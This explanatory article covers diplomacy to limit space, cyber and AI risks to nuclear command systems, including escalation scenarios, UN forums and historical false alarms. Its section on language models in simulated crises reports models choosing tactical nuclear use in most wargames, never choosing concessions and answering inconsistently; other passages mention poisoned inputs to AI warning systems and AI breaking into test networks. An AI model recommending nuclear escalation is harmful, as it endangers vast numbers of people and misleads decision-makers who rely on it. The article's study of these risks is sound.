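# Diplomacy to limit destabilising uses of space, cyber and AI technologies in the nuclear domain

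## Nuclear command systems, escalation and the UN bodies involved

In diplomacy on space, cyber and AI technologies in the nuclear domain, governments try to agree limits on three kinds of act that could push a crisis towards nuclear use: attacks on satellites, intrusions into military computer networks, and reliance on AI systems that may err. Most talks take place at the United Nations, in separate processes for outer space, cyber operations (diplomats say "information and communications technology", or ICT), military AI and nuclear weapons. The four subjects overlap in the system that warns a nuclear-armed state's leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the weapons.

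### From a missile launch to an order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures behind a nuclear decision. The American system is the best documented. By some estimates, it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions for it: monitoring events, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and keeping them ready.

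NC3 must meet two competing requirements. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that a president's order must always get through, even during an attack, and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Interference can undermine either requirement, by jamming a link needed to send a valid order or by creating a false signal that prompts an unwarranted one.

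Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traced the US nuclear command sequence. It begins with early warning, the satellites and radars that detect missile launches. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines almost at once and send the data through ground stations to three command centres: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, in Colorado; Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missile started, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect it in mid-flight. The Department of Defense wants both infrared and radar evidence because the two rely on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other. Senior officers then judge whether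 the warning is valid and report to the president over an emergency conference line.

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under such pressure might order a launch before radar had confirmed the satellite warning.

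The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and critics of prompt launch fear that a rushed decision could turn such an error into a war. Defenders answer that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. That answer is less convincing during a war in which the other side has already begun to disable satellites.

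Only the president can order a launch. He picks from prepared options in a briefcase that a military aide carries near him, the "football", and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon centre turns his choice into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which holds the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It can send the message within a minute. From there, in Knight-Boyle's account, the path depends on the weapon:

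- On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer check the order against a sealed card and take the firing key from a safe. A launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives.
- In the silo fields, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew "votes" by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would fly even if the other three crews refused. They can leave within two minutes.
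- Bombers can receive the order by way of a relay aircraft if the command centres on the ground are gone.

Nobody can recall a missile once it has left. A bomber crew can still turn back.

Command arrangements vary among the other nuclear states, and outsiders know less about them. In France the president alone decides on nuclear use, as in the United States, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. Three Russian officials have access to the codes, an arrangement meant to prevent any one person from launching alone. In China the authority seems to lie with the Central Military Commission or its chair. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems (the larger figure presumably includes NATO allies that host American bombs), and found no common standards among them. A diplomatic pledge to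 leave NC3 alone is hard to write when each government builds its system differently and most keep the details secret.

### Stability, escalation and entanglement

Diplomats usually justify limits on these technologies by appealing to strategic stability. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) defines this narrowly as a situation in which no state has an incentive to attack with nuclear weapons or to build up its nuclear forces. The first condition can fail when missiles are kept in silos, because their locations are known and a government that expects to lose them has a reason to fire them first. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so a government that trusts them to survive can wait. If a rival learned to track those submarines, their owner would want more of them, and the second condition would fail too.

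*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because that participant may be the adversary alone, a state can cross a threshold without knowing that it exists. This is called inadvertent escalation if the state intended the act but did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory, as opposed to an accident such as a bomb hitting the wrong building.

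*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes the scenario that worries specialists most. In a conventional war, one side attacks a satellite, radar or communications link to hamper the other side's conventional operations, but the same equipment also serves the other side's nuclear forces. The attacked side's leaders see part of their nuclear command system failing and cannot tell whether a nuclear strike will follow. If they plan to launch before incoming warheads land, they may conclude that they must use their weapons or lose them. Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov argue in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* that politicians and soldiers, including Russians, underestimate this danger because they firmly believe that any escalation would be deliberate.

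Entanglement makes the case possible. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, describes it as the intertwining of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities. The two kinds of forces may share satellites, networks, bases or types of missile. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear-armed missiles, according to research by Acton in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also support non-nuclear missions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the satellites that would carry a president's orders in a nuclear war also serve conventional forces. Missiles raise the same problem. An expert in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* imagines American forces hunting Chinese DF-26 missiles they believe are conventional and unknowingly destroying nuclear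 weapons.

In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields across Russia, apparently to hit the long-range aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine. Wan reports that an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did not press for one and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Entanglement therefore does not produce escalation by itself. But the raid was a fairly mild test, because it did not touch Russia's silos or submarines and Russian commanders could see exactly what they had lost. An attack that blinded Russia's early-warning systems would be much harder to assess.

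States keep entangling their forces partly because it is cheaper. Acton found that cost-cutting after the Cold War reduced the number of spare systems in American NC3, while its reliance on shared systems grew.

### Where states negotiate

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, to which all 193 member states belong, takes up disarmament every autumn. It votes on draft resolutions that then go to the full Assembly, where they need a majority to pass (two-thirds on questions that count as important under the UN Charter). No state has a veto, so a resolution can pass over the objections of nuclear-armed states, but it cannot oblige them to act. The committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025 and took recorded votes on 49 of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. One of the drafts was a new text on AI in nuclear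 command systems, which the Assembly passed that December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva exists to negotiate treaties, and all nine nuclear-armed states are among its 65 members. However, it acts only by consensus, so any member can block it, and it has negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of the mid-1990s. China and Russia introduced a draft treaty on weapons in space there in 2008. In December 2025 the General Assembly was still urging an early start to work on an updated version, by 123 votes to 52. It also repeated, by 177 votes to 2, that the Conference is the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum", as the United Nations reports. Yet in 2017 states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition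 of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) at a separate conference convened by the Assembly.

When states are not ready to negotiate, the Assembly tends to set up a working body. A group of governmental experts (GGE) brings together specialists from a limited number of states, often 15 to 25. An open-ended working group (OEWG) is open to every member state. Both normally report by consensus, so any participant can block or weaken a conclusion.

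For space, the Assembly merged two earlier groups into one OEWG on the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS). The group has two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028 to produce recommendations, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*. For cyber operations, an OEWG finished its work in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which also works by consensus.

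UN arrangements for military AI are less developed than those for space and cyber. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states share views but do not negotiate. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons also meets there, but under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five are also the "nuclear-weapon states" under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so the Council cannot bind any nuclear-weapon state against its will. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit.

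Parties to the NPT review it about every five years, most recently in 2026, and adopt a final document only by consensus. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. TPNW parties reach decisions more easily because they can vote by two-thirds majority when consensus fails and because none of them is nuclear-armed. The TPNW had 74 parties in October 2025.

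| Body | Subjects | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee and General Assembly | Space, cyber, AI, nuclear | Majority vote | Non-binding resolutions |
| Conference on Disarmament | Space, nuclear | Consensus | Treaties (none since the 1990s) |
| OEWG on an arms race in outer space | Space | Consensus | Recommendations |
| Global Mechanism | Cyber | Consensus | Reports |
| Informal exchanges in Geneva | AI | None | Exchange of views |
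| Security Council | Any threat to peace | Nine of 15 votes, no veto | Resolutions that can bind all members |
| NPT review conferences | Nuclear | Consensus | Final document |
| TPNW meetings | Nuclear | Consensus, failing that two-thirds | Decisions for its parties |

Few of these bodies cover more than one subject, and those that do either cannot make binding decisions or rarely reach agreement. In *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, Wan calls the nuclear, cyber and space talks "siloed", with little contact between their participants. The five nuclear-weapon states also hold talks among themselves, known as the P5 process. The Congressional Research Service reports that the second Trump administration has tried to advance some of its risk-reduction goals there.

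### What each kind of agreement binds a state to do

A treaty creates legal duties, but only for states that join it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) forbids far more, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Joining a treaty also takes time and domestic approval. In the United States, the Senate must consent to a treaty, whereas a political commitment may need no Senate action, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

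A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, however strong its wording. In its 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems, the Assembly "demanded" that human control and oversight be kept, but this created no legal duty, even for the 118 states that voted for it. The Assembly can direct the UN itself, which is why many resolutions set up further meetings.

The consensus report of a GGE or an OEWG is also not legally binding. It carries weight because every participant accepted it, which makes it hard for any of them to disown later. But states may still not act on it. In 2013 a GGE agreed on transparency and confidence-building measures for space, which are steps that make a state's behaviour easier to understand, such as notifying others of a launch. In December 2025 the Assembly was still calling on states to support the group's recommendations.

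In a political declaration, governments state publicly what they will or will not do. They can issue one quickly, but a successor can drop it as quickly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy cite that statement as progress but note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to it.

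In UN usage, a norm is a voluntary rule of behaviour that states have agreed to follow. It can appear in a report, a resolution or a declaration. Under a 2015 cyber norm, for example, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A state that ignores a norm risks blame and retaliation, but breaking the norm is not in itself grounds for a court case.

Governments and experts disagree about which of these instruments are worth pursuing, and four views dominate. Supporters of binding treaties argue that only legal prohibitions will restrain states in a crisis. Supporters of voluntary rules of behaviour think that states can agree sooner, and more usefully, to ban certain actions than to ban certain capabilities. Many states without nuclear weapons argue that they are entitled to demand limits from those that have them, because a nuclear war would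 also harm countries that were not fighting in it. Most nuclear-armed governments prefer to set the limits themselves, through national policy and talks with one another.

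## How satellite attacks, cyber intrusions and AI errors could lead to nuclear use

All four views assume that an attack on a satellite, an intrusion into a network or a mistake by an AI system could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, though none ever has. The concern is based on reasoning about each step of such an escalation, a handful of incidents, and games and simulations in which people or language models made the decisions.

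### A disabled satellite

Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, worked through what could follow from an attack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Applied to a war between China and the United States, their argument runs like this:

1. China fires conventional missiles at American bases in the region. American missile defences use data from early-warning satellites, so China disables some of those satellites to help its missiles get through.
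2. The same satellites would warn of a nuclear attack on the United States. Officials in Washington know that they are losing this warning but not why China wants it gone.
3. They conclude, wrongly, that China is clearing the way for a nuclear strike.
4. To protect the satellites that remain, the United States bombs Chinese anti-satellite weapons, perhaps deeper inside China than it has struck before, or threatens to use nuclear weapons.
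5. China's leaders already fear that American conventional weapons could destroy their nuclear forces. They disperse their mobile nuclear missiles to keep them safe, and Washington takes this for preparation to launch.

Acton and colleagues call Washington's error "misinterpreted warning". China's reaction is an example of crisis instability, in which a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons feels pressure to ready or use them.

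Washington might escalate even if it did not expect a nuclear strike. American strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying an enemy's weapons before it can fire them. To find mobile missiles in time, American forces would need very good sensors and communications. If they were losing these, officials might worry that they had to act now or lose the option for the rest of the war. Acton and colleagues call the time in which such strikes remain possible the "damage-limitation window".

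US attacks on Russia's early-warning systems could also raise the risk of nuclear use. Russia's early-warning radars track objects in space as well as missiles, so the United States might bomb them to protect its own satellites. If the United States attacked Russia's early-warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing its land-based missiles for launch, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars were also destroyed or detected an incoming strike.

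This reasoning is weakest in assuming that leaders would settle on the worst explanation. During a conventional missile campaign, the conventional motive for blinding a satellite would be fairly obvious. Acton and colleagues concede that few people in China or Russia regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, but think this disbelief makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who do not expect to be misread take fewer precautions in peacetime and judge ambiguous events more harshly in war.

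Entanglement may also prevent some attacks, because an enemy who knows that a satellite carries nuclear orders has a strong reason to leave it alone. *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (2023) describes a trade-off in which separating nuclear and conventional missions makes an attack less likely to escalate but more tempting. Between 1994 and 2020 the United States launched eleven satellites that can carry both nuclear orders and ordinary military traffic. It plans to replace them with two separate fleets, and expected the nuclear one to begin operating in 2031. The split resulted more from changes in how the Air Force buys equipment than from decisions about escalation. It will reduce the risk of escalation only if an enemy can tell the two fleets apart, and it does not cover the early-warning satellites in the scenario above.

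Early-warning satellites may become more attractive targets. Acton says they are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for most warning radars. If the United States deploys such gliders with conventional warheads, Russia and perhaps China will also rely on their early-warning satellites for conventional defence, which will give American commanders a reason to attack them. An attacker could target these satellites individually, which would not be possible with the nuclear anti-satellite weapon that Washington suspects Russia of developing.

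### A spy in the command network

Nuclear-armed states have a good defensive reason to spy on each other's command networks, because they want to know at once if a rival prepares to launch. Surveillance satellites in low orbit pass over a site only briefly, whereas malware in the right network might report continuously. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) examines what could happen when the other side finds the malware.

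Defenders who find malicious code in their network must work out what it does. That takes time, and in a crisis leaders may have to act before the analysts finish. Even if the analysts quickly establish that the code can only copy data, the intruder could send in destructive code the same way until the defenders find and fix the vulnerability. The defenders also know for certain that their protection failed. A government that hides its missile launchers under camouflage nets does not normally find out that a satellite has spotted them, but one that finds an intruder in its network knows that the launchers' locations may have leaked, and may fear that an attack on them is near.

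A government that fears a rival will sabotage its nuclear forces could react in several ways that would make nuclear use more likely. It could disperse its weapons or issue threats. It could give lower-ranking officers authority to launch in case the links to the capital fail. It could even remove the electronic locks on its weapons, for fear that a hacker might jam them shut. The last two steps would guard against sabotage but increase the risk of an unauthorised or mistaken launch.

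Acton adds two ways in which a state might be suspected of attacking a nuclear network it did not target. Its malware could spread there from a conventional military system, or a third country could be responsible for the intrusion. China, Russia and North Korea all have reason to penetrate American nuclear systems, and in a crisis with one of them Washington might blame the wrong one. Even without an intrusion, a government that fears its rival's hacking skills may blame the rival when an ageing component breaks down, because a good cyberattack is hard to detect.

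Specialists disagree about how exposed nuclear networks are. Acton quotes three Russian experts, including a former missile forces general, who consider Russia's command systems isolated and "in all probability, not vulnerable". Another influential Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new threats to nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) holds that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to get into such networks, but stresses that covert remote control of them is hard to gain. The skills needed may become easier to obtain, because according to the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), AI systems can now break into hardened test networks, at least when nobody is defending them.

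Discovering an intruder would be enough to start this chain of events, even if the intruder could only spy on the system and not control it. This is one reason some governments and experts want states to declare NC3 off limits to all cyber operations.

### A false output that officers accept

An AI system in the warning chain might classify sensor data, combine reports from several sources or draft the summary that a commander reads out to the president. Noisy data or an event unlike anything in its training could cause errors, and an enemy could tamper with its inputs. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making. No country has fired a salvo of nuclear missiles at another, so developers must train and test such a system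 on simulated attacks and on other kinds of launches.

A wrong AI output is dangerous mainly because the officers who receive it may not check it properly. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit called automation bias, and they have less chance to question it when they must decide within minutes. An output can also seem more certain as it is passed up the chain of command. A duty officer may know that a rating of "high" came from a model working with poor data, but the president may hear only the rating.

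If one AI model merges infrared and radar data into a single judgement, a fault in the model affects both, which defeats the purpose of having two kinds of sensor. Officers may also no longer notice when the sensors disagree.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Whatever their scope, these pledges do not remove the danger from AI errors, because language models could still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide.

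### How many minutes a president would have

The time a leader has to decide depends on how long a missile takes to arrive and how much of that time other people need. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructed the American procedure for responding to an attack by land-based missiles from Russia. He assumed that the United States would try to fire its own land-based missiles before the Russian warheads destroyed them. The table follows his timeline, using the longer figure in his range for reaching the president and his earliest time for the first explosions.

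| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missiles | 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews make a first assessment | 3 | 4 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 5 | 9 |
| Commander briefs the president on threat and options | 1 | 10 |
| **President decides** | **7** | **17** |
| President proves his identity; Pentagon sends the order | 3 | 20 |
| Crews check the order and start the launch | 2 | 22 |
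| Missiles leave their silos | 5 | 27 |

If the first warheads take 27 minutes to reach the United States, the president has seven minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the warheads arrive. Detecting, assessing and reporting the attack takes ten minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes another ten. If the flight takes 30 minutes, the president has ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes", while the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the maximum at twelve. A missile fired from a submarine close by, with a flight of 15 minutes, would arrive before those 20 minutes of other steps were complete. The United States could not then launch all its land-based missiles in time, however fast the president decided.

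Faster analysis could shorten only some of these steps. Satellites already transmit their data immediately, and the president must still come to the phone. If AI halved the four minutes spent on assessment and briefing, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But the radars that confirm an attack cannot detect the missiles until 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and software cannot change that. The two extra minutes would come before the radars could detect anything, so the president would still have two to seven minutes between radar confirmation and the deadline at minute 17.

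AI could also reduce the time a president has to decide how to respond. If a model flagged an attack that the warning crews doubted, and they spent four minutes finding out why, the president would have three minutes instead of seven, unless the crews skipped that check to save time.

AI might help more before any missile is launched, because a few hours' notice would be far more useful than two minutes. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, recommended getting better at spotting signs that an adversary is preparing to act, so that officials could start work on the options earlier. It also described better tools for showing a president what is happening as valuable. These recommendations were not specifically about AI, but AI could plausibly speed up the search through large amounts of intelligence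 for signs of an adversary's preparations.

The deadline is partly a choice. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, well after the first warheads have landed, so retaliation does not depend on a decision by minute 17. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials in the Carter administration were already objecting that policy should not require a president to decide in a few minutes. Chambers and colleagues nevertheless advised against giving up the option of a prompt launch, because they think it helps to deter an attack.

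### Incidents

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors the alarm was false. As David Hoffman reported in *The Washington Post* in 1999, Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

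Petrov's case comes close to the AI scenario, since a machine gave a high-confidence false alarm to an officer with minutes to respond. It shows that such errors occur, but not that another officer would have accepted the alarm, or that Soviet leaders would have launched if he had. Petrov had a rough idea of what a real attack would look like, and the alarm did not fit it. A more plausible false alarm from an AI system would be harder to doubt.

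The closest public case involving a network intrusion dates from February 1998, when the United States, preparing to bomb Iraq, discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States, as Acton recounts. The mistake had no grave consequences, but the networks were not nuclear ones and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Acton also cites Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators reassuring readings, which is evidence that an intruder can control what the people in charge believe.

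On 24 February 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a cyberattack hit the satellite internet network of the American company Viasat. According to Wan, the attackers were probably targeting the Ukrainian military's communications, but they also cut off customers elsewhere in Europe who shared the network, including wind turbine operators in Germany. Wan mentions other cyber incidents in the same war that set off false missile alarms, and warns that such events could lead to conventional or even nuclear retaliation if both sides had nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none, so the Viasat attack is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

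Ukraine's drone strike of June 2025 hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers but drew no nuclear response. Wan's count of the bombers comes from an article on the Russian website Pravda.ru and is uncertain. Wan is more interested in Moscow's uncertainty about whether Ukraine meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States or anyone else in advance. The possibility of Western help mattered because Russia had widened its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed state.

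Somebody showed restraint in all these cases, as sceptics can fairly point out. But the cases are few, none involved an attack by one nuclear-armed state on another's warning or command system, and governments keep many such episodes secret.

### Wargames and survey experiments

Many studies have examined whether cyber operations cause escalation, and most have found that they seldom do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reviewed case studies, survey experiments and earlier wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Some of that work suggests that they can encourage restraint. Nearly all of it concerns ordinary cyber operations, because there is no large set of known attacks on nuclear command networks to study.

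Schneider and colleagues therefore built a game about such an attack. Between 2018 and 2020 they ran it with 580 players, who ranged from students to military officers and a former head of state. The players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in the territory and threatened to use "any means" to hold it. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

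The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Others learned both facts or neither.

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable themselves did so, as did 11% of those that had it and were vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear arms. This does not fit the idea that fear of losing one's nuclear weapons drives escalation, because the teams that were only vulnerable should then have been the quickest to use them.

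Many vulnerable players said the weakness had held them back, because they were not sure their own missiles would work. But it also led some teams to plan for automatic launch or to give lower commanders launch authority. One team ordered those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only its command network.

In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness used it, as did 92% of those with both. More than 30% of the teams that had not received the weapon still included it in their plans. Teams often combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons because they thought it gave them a chance to disarm the enemy. Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the other side's.

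This is the best experimental evidence available, and it counts against the common "use them or lose them" story. It does not test the story about espionage, in which a government that discovers an intruder may not know whether it faces a weapon or a spy. Vulnerable teams knew that the neighbour had a weapon against their command network, though they could not be sure how well it would work or how long its effects would last. The researchers also made the weapon far more powerful than a real one was likely to be, and teams made a single move without a live opponent, so a spiral of reactions could not develop. The percentages for nuclear use are based on small groups (21% of 24 teams is about five).

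States often break into networks in peacetime to prepare for later attacks, and such preparations are difficult to distinguish from spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines Chinese and American leaders' views and how both countries organise cyber operations. It concludes that one cannot dismiss the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries.

Survey experiments are cheaper than games and can reach more people, but they hold participants' attention less well. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to online players and to survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents. Neither method can reproduce the fear of a leader who believes real missiles may be on the way.

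### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play national leaders or their advisers. These studies test what a model would recommend, but not whether an officer would follow it. Jensen and colleagues summarise two early studies as finding a tendency to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames between invented countries, in which most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

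In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different, from a list of 30 ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, which ranged from a small concession to surrender.

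Payne's most relevant finding for decisions under pressure is that GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot isolate the effect of time. Each deadline was a set number of turns, after which the losing side's defeat was final. This resembles the situation of a leader facing defeat more than that of an officer checking a warning. Each game also had a winner, which may have encouraged models to treat nuclear weapons as a way to win.

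Jensen and colleagues tested more models on much simpler tasks. International relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

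These rates are hard to compare with Payne's, since a single multiple-choice question gives a model no opponent to react to and no losing position to escape. They also do not estimate the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis, because the scenarios were deliberately tense and offered only five options. A model's inconsistency may matter more than its aggression to anyone considering it as an adviser. Individual models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three models.

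Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, and a newer model may be more consistent or less inclined to escalate. To find out, a government would have to repeat the tests on its own system, with its own prompts, each time the model changed.

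## The case for binding treaties

Russia, China, India and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, hold that only legally binding agreements can prevent an arms race in space or in computer networks, and that voluntary rules can at best supplement them. They have put most of their effort into space, where one binding ban already exists but leaves much uncovered.

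### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

Article IV of the United Nations' *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) prohibits the parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and weapons tests there.

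The ban applies to stationing weapons, so a ballistic missile may still carry a nuclear warhead through space to a target. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but the term is usually understood to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Article IV does not mention conventional weapons in orbit, missiles fired at satellites from the ground, jamming or hacking. A minority of analysts argue that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes exclude all weapons.

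Article IV is still the most useful space rule in force for nuclear stability because it bans warheads in orbit, which could reach a capital with far less warning than missiles fired from another continent. It also outlaws the orbital nuclear anti-satellite weapon that Washington suspects Russia of developing. The General Assembly reaffirmed the ban in December 2024 by 167 votes to 4, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Russia voted against the resolution, having vetoed a similar text in the Security Council that April, and China abstained. Their votes are surprising because the two countries are the leading advocates of binding law in space. However, the resolution also endorsed a mix of legal obligations and political commitments, and Russia wants new agreements to cover all weapons in space.

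On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". It had never before acknowledged having weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Meink did not say what the weapons are, and they may jam satellites instead of destroying them. Unless they are weapons of mass destruction, which nobody has suggested, they do not violate Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop expanding its deployments and to safeguard "global strategic stability", according to MundoNow's *US Confirms Space Weapons Deployment as China and Russia Respond* (2026). Supporters of a new treaty saw the announcement as confirming their long-standing argument that Article IV leaves a gap by not banning other weapons in orbit.

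### Why they distrust voluntary rules

A government can abandon a voluntary rule that becomes inconvenient, and the United States recently showed how quickly a position can change. United Nations meeting records show that the First Committee approved its traditional resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space without a vote in 2021 and 2023. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote and opposed the text, joined only by Israel.

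States can leave treaties too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from putting missile defences in space, until Washington withdrew in June 2002 after giving six months' notice. Russia and China presented their first joint outline of a treaty on space weapons in Geneva the same month. Their later draft also allows withdrawal with six months' notice. A treaty's advantage here is that a state must announce its departure and give reasons, so others have time to react.

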